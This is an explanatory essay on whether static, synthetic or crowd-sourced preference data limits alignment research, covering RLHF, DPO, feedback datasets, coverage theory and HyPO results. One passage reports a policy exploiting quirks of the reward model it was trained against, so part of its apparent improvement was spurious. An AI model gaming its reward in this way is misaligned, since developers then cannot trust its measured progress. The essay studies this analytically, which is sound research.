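# Does static, synthetic or crowd-sourced feedback data limit alignment and reasoning research?

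## What is human feedback data, and how does it change a model?

Feedback data consists of recorded judgements of a language model's outputs, such as which of two answers is better or whether a step in a calculation is right. It is called human feedback data when people make the judgements. Developers use feedback data to train and test models.

Developers use this data late in training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Continuing a webpage is a different task from answering a question helpfully, so developers use feedback to train the model to do the second. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with its pretrained model GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote model answers to some prompts and ranked GPT-3's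 answers to other prompts. They preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The written answers covered about 13,000 prompts and the rankings about 33,000, a tiny amount of data compared with a pretraining corpus. If so little data has such a large effect, its faults could matter a great deal. They could limit the models that developers train on it and, separately, what researchers can study with it.

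### From one preference pair to a trained model

The usual unit of feedback is the preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better. Suppose someone asks why the Moon always shows the same side to the Earth. A language model samples each token from a set of probabilities, so it can give two different responses to the same prompt. The first explains, over a paragraph, that the Moon turns on its axis once in the time it takes to go round the Earth. The second is a single sentence claiming that the Moon does not turn at all. An annotator marks the first as better, and the prompt, the responses and the mark go into the dataset. Developers can also collect many pairs from one ranking. Ouyang's labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking.

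To learn from the mark, a developer needs some assumption about how people choose. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a hidden score, its reward, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the reward, $\Delta$ is the difference between the two rewards and the sign $\succ$ means "beats". The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. If the two Moon answers have rewards of 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and people prefer the first about 73% of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. The formula contains no absolute standard of quality, so a preferred answer can still be wrong. Lambert's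 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that it is only better than the alternative shown beside it.

Nobody can observe the hidden rewards, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to estimate them. It is typically a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training minimises this loss:

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

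Here $\phi$ is the reward model's parameters, $D$ is the dataset, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winning and losing responses, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. If the reward model scores the Moon answers at 2.0 and 1.0, this pair contributes a loss of 0.31. If the annotator had marked the other answer, the pair would contribute 1.31, and training would push the two scores towards the opposite order. A reward model's estimates also apply, to some extent, to people whose choices it wasn't trained on. When Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and held one out at a time, their reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%.

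Next comes reinforcement learning. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big(r_\phi(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

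where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the language model, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they move apart, and the number $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

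The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only for responses like the ones it was trained on. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against one of the two. Up to about 150,000 training samples, the two reward models gave the language model broadly similar scores. After that, the one it was trained against gave higher scores than the other, so part of the apparent improvement came from quirks of that reward model.

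The penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Say the reference model gives the two Moon answers equally often. With $\beta = 0.5$, a reward gap of 1.0 makes the first answer about 7 times as probable as the second; with $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is about 22,000. A response that the reference model never gives stays at zero whatever its reward.

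Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this solution to do away with the separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

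$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Each fraction measures how much a response's probability has changed since training began. At the start, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the first Moon answer while halving that of the second, the loss falls to 0.63. Each update raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with larger changes for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or outperformed reinforcement learning on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

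In reinforcement learning, the language model keeps writing new responses for the reward model to score. But basic DPO never samples from the model during training, so the model learns only from the preference pairs already in the dataset.

Either way, the model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, so a change made for the Moon question also alters its answers to other questions. Thousands of pairs together shift the model's general behaviour. It is harder to predict from any one pair which behaviour will shift, because the annotator may have chosen the first Moon answer for being true or for being longer.

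### How much information one mark holds

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A mark showing which of two responses is better can hold at most one bit, and it holds less if the winner was predictable. Errors also reduce the information, so a mark that is right with probability $p$ holds $1 - H(p)$ bits, where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty. For $p = 0.75$ the entropy is 0.81, which leaves about 0.19 bits.

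An accuracy of 75% is a reasonable guess. In Bai and colleagues' study, crowd workers (paid annotators recruited without requiring expertise in the subject) agreed with Anthropic researchers about 63% of the time. Two people who are each right 75% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, agree in $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of cases. Ouyang's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which on the same assumptions means an accuracy of about 84% and 0.36 bits per mark. These conversions assume that every pair of responses has a right answer. Where two people have different tastes, low agreement is no evidence that either made a mistake.

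Bai and colleagues' dataset contains about 162,000 comparisons. At 0.19 bits each, the preference labels total roughly 31,000 bits, or less than 4 kilobytes, about as much as a page or two of plain text.

The data can still teach a model useful things, partly because the responses are themselves text. DPO raises the probability of the actual words in the winning response, so a pair can pass on things that the mark does not contain. Much of the relevant knowledge is also in the model already, and the mark only has to select it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives a comparison from mathematics, where the reward came from checking answers and not from people's preferences. Training on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplies about 320,000 bits if every attempt yields one. The models still improved at mathematics, and adjusting about 3 million added parameters for a model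 of 8 billion worked as well as adjusting the whole model, as one would expect if there was little information to absorb.

A written reason can give far more information than a mark. "The second answer is false, because the Moon turns once in every orbit" identifies the error, supplies the correct fact and rules out length as the reason for the choice. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that comparisons and rankings leave out, among other things, the reasons for a preference and its strength. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a comment names the best action and the learner doesn't need to work out how good the others are.

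Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested how much such text helps. They had an 8-billion-parameter model attempt a problem, receive a written critique and try again, then trained it to produce the improved attempt from the original prompt alone. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, it reached 80% accuracy, compared with 37% for training on rewards alone. On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, the gain was small, from 53% to 55%. Replacing the critique with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect gave worse results. But the critic was a 235-billion-parameter model, so some of the benefit may come from its greater ability, and human annotators' comments might help less.

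Preference judgments can also conflict with written feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised responses with or without written feedback. The revisions made without it fixed fewer of the problems identified in the feedback, but a model judge preferred them in most settings. A dataset built from that judge's choices would favor responses that left more of these problems unfixed. Human judges might have chosen differently.

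Developers also use training signals other than marks and comments. A demonstration is a complete answer that someone writes for the model to imitate. Step labels record whether each step of a solution is right, so a sound method with one slip does not count as a total failure. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to score a response. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a final answer matches the known one.

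### When, by whom, and judged by whom

For any form of feedback, it matters when the data was collected, who or what wrote the responses, and who or what judged them. The words "static", "synthetic" and "crowd-sourced" tend to blur these distinctions. Data is static if people collect it once and do not refresh it as models, prompts or opinions change. The opposite ideal is on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the current version of the model in training, though Lambert notes that practitioners often stretch the term to cover closely related models. "Synthetic" can refer to the prompts, the responses or the judgments, so a dataset can be synthetic in one respect and human in another.

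Three early public datasets show how the combinations vary. For HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless"), collected by Bai and colleagues, crowd workers chatted with a model of 52 billion parameters and chose between two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness part they picked the more helpful response; in the harmlessness part they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. Roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the early data. The researchers spot-checked the workers' writing rather than their choices and did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred responses with broken web links. The interface recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers used this only to drop the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. Most of the comparisons came from fixed models, but the final 22,000 came from models that the team updated about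 once a week for five weeks.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset built almost entirely by volunteers. More than 13,500 of them wrote prompts, wrote replies in the role of the assistant and ranked one another's replies. The dataset holds 161,443 messages in 35 languages, including 8,576 synthetic ones. A small number of very active users contributed a large share.

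*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, instead of human judges. The dataset contains 63,967 instructions from six public datasets, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 that included GPT-4. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a critique of it. Developers commonly turn such scores into preference pairs by matching the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

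| Dataset | When collected | Who or what wrote the responses | Who or what judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Mostly from fixed models; last portion from models updated about weekly | Language models | Crowd workers |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | One collection drive before release | Volunteers, with a small synthetic share | Volunteers |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | One collection before release | 17 language models | GPT-4 |

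These releases are static data for anyone who downloads them today, including the part of HH-RLHF that was fresh when the team collected it. HH-RLHF also has synthetic responses and crowd-sourced judgements, so all three terms apply to it. In UltraFeedback, both the responses and the judgements are synthetic. If a model trained on UltraFeedback beats one trained on HH-RLHF, it is unclear whether the judge made the difference, because the prompts and responses changed too. Isolating the effect of one property requires an experiment that holds the others fixed.

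Leading developers no longer use these datasets. Lambert describes companies buying human preference data from specialist vendors in weekly batches, under contracts that typically last about six weeks, so that later batches can use responses from newer versions of the model. Newer public datasets exist, such as NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, but he writes that as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Outside researchers therefore cannot trace such a model's behaviour back to the judgements that shaped it.

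## What exactly is the complaint about today's datasets?

Sun, Shen and van der Schaar (2025) state the complaint most compactly in *OpenReview Should be Protected and Leveraged as a Community Asset*, a position paper that argues for a view instead of reporting new results. They say that benchmarks in reasoning research and alignment research (which tries to make models act on human intentions and values) often draw on "static, synthetic, or crowd-sourced" data. They consider this data shallower than what experts produce when they deliberate by giving reasons, answering objections and sometimes revising their judgement. They want researchers to look for such deliberation in the peer reviews on OpenReview, a website that hosts reviews for machine-learning conferences.

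Sun and colleagues argue that the usual datasets often miss the complexity and disagreement in expert judgement. Developers depend on human feedback, and much of the supervision behind recent progress consists of crowd workers' annotations, model-generated preferences, or binary votes. Experts who judge difficult work weigh it from several sides, disagree, and try to reach a consensus, but a choice between two answers doesn't record any of this.

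The sentence is about benchmarks, but four of the six works it cites are training datasets. HH-RLHF contains crowd workers' choices, and UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's scores. The other two datasets contain worked solutions that models wrote for other models to imitate. One has 1.4 million examples, and the other has two million from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The remaining two works are a version of AlpacaEval, an automatic evaluator, that corrects for the length of answers, and a survey of evaluation methods. The difference matters because a flawed training set can make a model worse, while a flawed benchmark only misleads people about how good the model is.

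Sun and colleagues also include a table comparing OpenReview with 14 other datasets on whether experts produced them, whether they receive updates and whether their tasks are open-ended. Only OpenReview gets a tick for updates. Five of the others get a tick for expertise, and five more, including HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant, get an intermediate mark. But only three of the 14 are preference or alignment datasets, and the table leaves out all three of the model-made datasets that the sentence cites. Some marks are also debatable. For example, PeerRead, an older collection of peer reviews, gets a cross for open-endedness, while OpenReview gets a tick. The table describes the datasets but provides no evidence that any of them held a model back.

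Sun and colleagues make a slightly different complaint about reasoning benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH, which test mathematics, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They grant that such datasets drove rapid progress, but object that the best models now get nearly everything right on many of them and that most reward one correct final answer. A model whose two mistakes cancel out scores as well as one that reasoned correctly, and experts have nothing to argue about when a question has a single accepted answer. This description of the benchmarks is fair, but it doesn't follow that they have held reasoning back, because a single known answer also lets a program check millions of attempts.

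Sun and colleagues report no training experiment, such as one comparing a model trained on expert deliberation with one trained on crowd workers' labels. Their only simulation concerns how bad reviewing habits might spread among reviewers. Their complaint is therefore a hypothesis about models, and a fairly loose one until someone separates the claims it combines.

### Four claims and how to test them

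A dataset can have one of these faults without the others. Specialists could label a dataset once, which would make it static but neither synthetic nor crowd-sourced. UltraFeedback includes written critiques that give reasons, but GPT-4 wrote them. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) lists separate weaknesses for crowd annotation, preference pairs and synthetic data, and adds that experts who write alone overlook what they know too well to mention.

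One claim is that fixed datasets don't cover what later models do. A preference pair from 2022 compares two responses that a 2022 model might give, but a newer model makes mistakes that nobody could have labeled then. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model with the same method, prompts, judge and number of labels, using old responses for one copy and on-policy responses for the other. The claim gains support if the second copy does better, especially if its lead grows as training moves the model further from its starting point, and loses support if both do equally well. Separately, data can go out of date because people change their minds, which researchers would have to check by giving the same prompts to comparable people some years apart.

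The claim about synthetic data is that a model cannot add knowledge or judgement it lacks. A weaker model can still learn a great deal from a stronger one, and a model might judge better when it has more time, or when a program checks its work, than when it answers straight away. Researchers could test the claim by training a student model on another model's feedback and a copy of the student on human feedback, then giving both questions whose answers are known independently. The claim holds up if the student stops at its teacher's level and repeats the teacher's mistakes while the copy goes further. A student that overtakes its teacher without any outside information would be evidence against it.

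Another complaint is that crowd workers miss what experts see. Researchers can test this by having both groups judge the same responses, preferably in a subject such as medicine where they can establish who was right, since some disagreement is only a matter of taste. Even if crowd workers are less accurate, the trained model may not be affected, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many labels. If nine workers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if the false answer sounds more convincing and each worker is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time, and adding workers lowers that further. To support the complaint, researchers need to show that crowd workers tend to favor the same wrong answers, and that models trained on their labels learn to do so too.

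The last claim is that a bare label loses the reasons for a judgement. The label obviously leaves them out, but a model might infer them from thousands of labels. To test this directly, researchers could collect a label and an explanation from the same people for the same pairs, then train one model on the labels alone and another on both. Explanations take longer to write, so for a fair comparison they would need to spend the same money on each dataset, which would buy more labels for the first model. If the extra labels helped as much as the explanations, the loss of reasons would not matter much for training.

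The quality of the answers in a dataset can confound all four tests. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that the quality of the chosen responses is the main factor in DPO results, while the quality of the rejected ones matters less. An expert dataset could therefore produce better results because it contains better answers, even if the experts were no better than anyone else at choosing between answers.

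These tests concern the models, but the complaint is also about what researchers can learn. Someone who wants to know how an expert responds to an objection needs a record of her judgement before and after it. HH-RLHF has no such record, and no training method can recover one. Researchers can establish this by looking at the dataset, whereas they have to train a model to establish a limit on models. A dataset can have one limit without the other. A company could train an excellent model on bare labels that reveal almost nothing about why people chose as they did, or own a rich archive of expert arguments that doesn't improve its models' scores. Sun and colleagues move between the two limits, sometimes writing about testbeds for research and sometimes about the supervision that shaped today's assistants.

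### Others who blame the data

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that most alignment research works on algorithms and assumes the data reflects what people want. They call for "data-centric" work on how accurate the feedback is and how well it represents different people. Like Sun and colleagues, they object to feedback that captures a single moment, and to feedback from models, which depends on what those models learned. But they also re-examined part of HH-RLHF by hand.

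Yeh and colleagues attributed only 2% of the cases where annotators tended to disagree about a pair to mislabelling. In 37%, annotators agreed about what was wrong with a response but not about how much it mattered. Another 29% came from different criteria, such as whether a good assistant answers at once or asks a question first, and 28% from subjective requests such as travel tips. In a separate group of pairs, the annotators agreed that both responses were bad. In one, a user planned to rob a neighbour's house and neither response tried to stop him. The original workers had to pick a winner because they had no way to mark both as bad.

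These findings suggest that the data has faults, but not especially that annotators lacked expertise. Specialists would also have had to pick a winner between two bad answers, and they too can disagree over thresholds. Letting annotators reject both answers might fix more than hiring specialists would. Yeh and colleagues do cite earlier work in which a committee of reward models flagged labels that looked wrong, and models trained on the cleaned dataset did significantly better than models trained on the original.

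Researchers cannot easily tell what such cleaning removes. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) points out that there are no known correct labels for preferences, so researchers judge a cleaning method by how well the model trained on the cleaned data performs. This doesn't show how many bad labels the method missed or how many good ones it removed. The benefit of cleaning also varied with the dataset, the model and the training algorithm. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) also reports uneven benefits. Its method samples responses from the model being trained and keeps only examples on which several evaluators agree. Training on just 1,871 of these examples improved Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on several benchmarks, but the results on a Llama model were mixed.

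### Others who look elsewhere

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varied the data and the training method separately, and in its experiments the data mattered most. Better preference data improved instruction-following and truthfulness by up to 8%. The training method, which some researchers blame more than the data, had a smaller effect. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. These are the largest gains on different tests, so the ratio between them means little.

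Methods can also differ in ways that scores don't show. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared the internal effects of six methods on three model architectures. After DPO, it was often harder to read preferences from the model's internal activity with a simple linear test, while PPO largely preserved that structure. An effect found with DPO alone may therefore come from the method rather than the data, though the comparison doesn't establish which method gives better answers. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes a further problem, which he calls objective mismatch. Developers train a reward model to predict which response people prefer, but their goal is a good language model, and better predictions don't necessarily produce one.

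A deeper objection is that preferences are the wrong target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the idea that an aligned system is one that maximally satisfies a person's preferences, or the summed preferences of many people. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises developers for using preferences in place of values, and for treating those preferences as uniform and unchanging.

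Combining preferences can fail even when every judge is careful. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) draws on voting theory to note that preference data need not fit any single set of scores. Suppose three experts rank answers A, B and C. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward model would need to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. The best the Bradley-Terry model can do is give all three the same score and predict 50% for every pair, when the true figure is 67%. Replacing crowd workers with experts does not solve this problem. Recording the experts' reasons might help, if the reasons showed that they were answering different questions.

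The most radical alternative is that human data of any kind is the limit. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that systems which imitate people can become competent at many tasks but are unlikely to surpass people in important ones. They think that human data good enough to improve a strong model will soon run out, and that by definition it doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. They see the same weakness in feedback from experts who judge a proposed experiment before anyone has run it, which they call "human prejudgement". In their view, a system that learns from such judgements cannot discover a strategy that its judges undervalue.

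They would replace these judgements with "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened. Instead of an expert assessing a cake recipe in advance, for example, someone who ate the cake would report whether it was good. A tutoring system could learn from its students' exam results. Their main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

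Sun and colleagues cite Silver and Sutton, among others, for the growing importance of human feedback. This is odd, because Silver and Sutton credit human feedback with rapid progress but want it to play a much smaller part. Both groups agree that a fixed stock of synthetic data soon becomes inadequate, but Sun and colleagues see experts as the remedy, while Silver and Sutton see them as another limit.

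The height of that ceiling depends on the task. Lambert points out that people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one, so a model can learn from judges it outperforms. Silver and Sutton's argument applies when the judges wouldn't recognise the better answer if they saw it. Their remedy requires a measurable consequence. AlphaProof had a program to check every proof, but no instrument can measure whether an essay is wise or a criticism fair. Silver and Sutton accept that one measure is not enough to steer a general assistant, and they suggest that users' feedback could select and adjust the measures, which would still leave some role for human judgement.

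Both men have since founded ventures to pursue the idea. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence (Fortune, 2026), and Sutton cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his cofounder call synthetic data "a big mistake".

### What the laboratories keep private

The companies with the largest models could probably settle several of these disputes, but they publish very little about their feedback data. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documents for six model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Only one project in the survey, by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, released its preference data. Some documents from 2022 and 2023 explain in detail how the company hired and instructed its annotators. Later ones contain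 much less, and the most recent OpenAI and Anthropic documents surveyed don't mention whether or how the companies used human data. According to the Llama and Qwen documents, models generated most of the training data for the alignment stage.

Competition is one likely reason for the silence. Lambert adds that contracts with data vendors often forbid the buyer to release the data. He puts a typical contract at about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away while the two sides work out what they want. Outsiders usually don't see the instructions to annotators either, so they cannot check whether a finished model behaves as those instructions intended.

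Some developers partly disclose how they built their datasets. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes starting with about a million conversations, sampling five new responses from the model for each, and keeping about 700,000 conversations after filtering. But the starting set mixes open and proprietary data, so nobody outside the company can repeat the process with one part changed.

This secrecy limits research however good the hidden data is. A laboratory might already be paying specialists to argue over answers and record their reasons, and outside researchers would learn nothing from it. Most public evidence therefore comes from open datasets, several of them years old, and from models small enough for a university to train. It is hard to say whether this evidence overstates or understates how much poor feedback limits large models. A large model may already have the knowledge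 that a small one must get from its feedback, so poor labels would do it less harm. But it may also have learned everything that crowd workers can teach while the small model is still improving, so the small model's progress would hide the limit.

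## What does a model lose when its feedback data is fixed?

A fixed dataset contains judgements of only some of the responses a model could give. Training changes which responses the model gives, so the model can drift towards text that nobody has judged. The harm depends partly on the dataset's coverage, meaning the extent to which it includes the kinds of responses the trained model might produce, and partly on whether the method samples new responses during training.

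### How much coverage each method needs

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) work out how much coverage different training methods need, assuming that the stored responses came from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For each response, they divide how often a trained model $\pi$ gives it by how often $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ does, then take the largest ratio. A ratio of 10 means that the trained model gives some response ten times as often as the reference model. If the ratio is infinite, the trained model gives a response that the reference model never gives, so the data cannot contain it.

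Global coverage sets one limit on this ratio for every possible model:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}} \quad\text{for all } \pi$$

The limit $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ must hold even for a model that gives the same response every time, whichever response that is, so the reference model must give every response with a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ different responses of 100 tokens, so at least one has a probability of $10^{-470}$ or less. $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ must therefore be at least $10^{470}$, which is too large to guarantee anything useful.

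Local coverage limits the probability ratio only for models whose average KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\varepsilon$. This limit, $C_\varepsilon$, is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ and can be far smaller. But a small KL divergence does not ensure a small ratio. A divergence of 0.1 allows a response's probability to rise from about one in 2.2 million to one in 100, a ratio of 22,000. Song and colleagues therefore assume that $C_\varepsilon$ is reasonably small and do not measure it for a real dataset.

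The main result concerns offline contrastive methods, of which DPO is the best known. These methods learn from stored pairs of preferred and rejected responses and never sample from the model. Suppose DPO fits the rewards behind people's choices with an average squared error of $\epsilon$ on responses like those in the data. With global coverage, the resulting model falls short of the best one by at most a multiple of $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Without global coverage there is no guarantee, because some model fits the data just as well and still scores minus infinity on the objective that DPO is meant to maximise. For online reinforcement learning, local coverage is enough to limit the shortfall to a multiple of $C_\varepsilon\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

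The guarantee for reinforcement learning also assumes that the reward model's scores always stay between $-R'$ and $R'$. Moving away from the reference model can then raise the average reward by at most $2R'$, so a KL penalty above $2R'$ would outweigh any gain, and the divergence cannot exceed $2R'/\beta$. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 20. If the reward model could give an unseen response an unlimited score, reinforcement learning would fail as badly as DPO. Song and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because developers routinely clip or rescale rewards, but DPO has no separate reward to clip.

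### Two policies that the data cannot tell apart

A small example, adapted from their proof, shows what goes wrong. A prompt has three possible responses, and a policy is the set of probabilities with which a model gives them. The reference policy is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and $\beta$ is 1. The dataset compares only the first two responses, and people prefer the first 75% of the time.

Both compared responses started at 0.5, so their starting probabilities cancel in the DPO loss and only the ratio of the new ones matters. The loss is lowest when that ratio is 3, because $\sigma(\log 3) = 0.75$. Many policies have this ratio, including these two:

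| Policy | First response ÷ second | Average DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 3 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) | 3 | 0.56 | Infinite |

A model with the second policy nearly always gives a response that nobody has judged, and that response could be excellent or dangerous. A million more comparisons of the first two responses would not help, since both policies predict them equally well.

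A KL penalty on fresh samples distinguishes the two policies. To compute it, the developer samples responses from the policy in training and averages $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over them. The average for the first policy is $0.75\log 1.5 + 0.25\log 0.5 = 0.13$. The second policy gives the third response 96% of the time, and each such sample contributes $\log(0.96/0)$, which is infinite. Real models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, but the penalty still works if the reference probability is small. If it were 0.001, the second policy's penalty would be about 6.5, roughly 50 times that of the first.

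On the stored responses, the second policy's log ratios are only −2.8 and −3.9. The third response is not among them, so the calculation misses the probability that moved to it. DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but it applies the penalty only through the responses in the dataset, so the policy can still drift from the reference model.

The proof establishes that the DPO loss permits the second policy, but training may not reach it. If each response had its own score, comparing the first two would never change the third's score, and training would end near the first policy. But a language model's responses share parameters, so probability can move to text outside the data. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with DPO. The preferred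 and rejected responses both became less probable, so other responses must have become more probable. With a 7-billion-parameter model and UltraFeedback, the preferred responses became more probable and the rejected ones less probable. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that the responses in UltraFeedback were easier to tell apart because they came from models of different ability.

Shifting probability to responses outside the data can also help. Song and colleagues describe a model that places three responses on a line, with the second halfway between the others, and starts with a probability of one third for each. If people compare only the first two and prefer the second 73% of the time, DPO with $\beta = 1$ shifts probability along the line, to about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both judged responses become less probable, and the unjudged third becomes the most probable. If quality really increases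 along the line, the model now favours the best response even though it was never in the data. But the same shift is a mistake if the third response goes too far, as when a slightly more polite answer is better but a fawning one is worse.

### What fresh samples added in the experiments of 2024

Song and colleagues added the missing penalty in a method called hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on stored pairs, samples a few responses from the current model, and adds a KL penalty computed on those samples. Nobody judges the new samples, so HyPO uses no more information about human preferences than DPO does.

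They trained models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with three runs of each and GPT-4 as the judge. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model, Llama 3, on UltraFeedback, changing only its last four layers to save computation.

| Test | Before training | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1.4B: win rate | – | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Summaries, 1.4B: KL divergence | – | 44.9 | 27.1 |
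| Summaries, 2.8B: win rate | – | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Summaries, 2.8B: KL divergence | – | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Chat, AlpacaEval 2.0: length-corrected win rate | 26.0% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Chat, MT-Bench: average score out of 10 | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The fall in KL divergence is large and fits the theory, but the gains in quality are less certain. For the smaller summariser, the win rates differ by about four points, while the standard deviation across runs is about 2.5 for each method. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, HyPO avoided the damage that DPO caused but brought no improvement. Standard reinforcement learning with PPO still won more often than HyPO on summaries, although it needs a separate reward model and more computation.

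Tajwar and colleagues varied the freshness of the responses more directly. They used PPO to update a model on 64 responses at a time and varied how many responses they sampled before each round of updates, from 64 to 256. At 256, many of the updates used responses from a slightly older version of the model. They began with artificial preferences about length so that they would know the true reward exactly.

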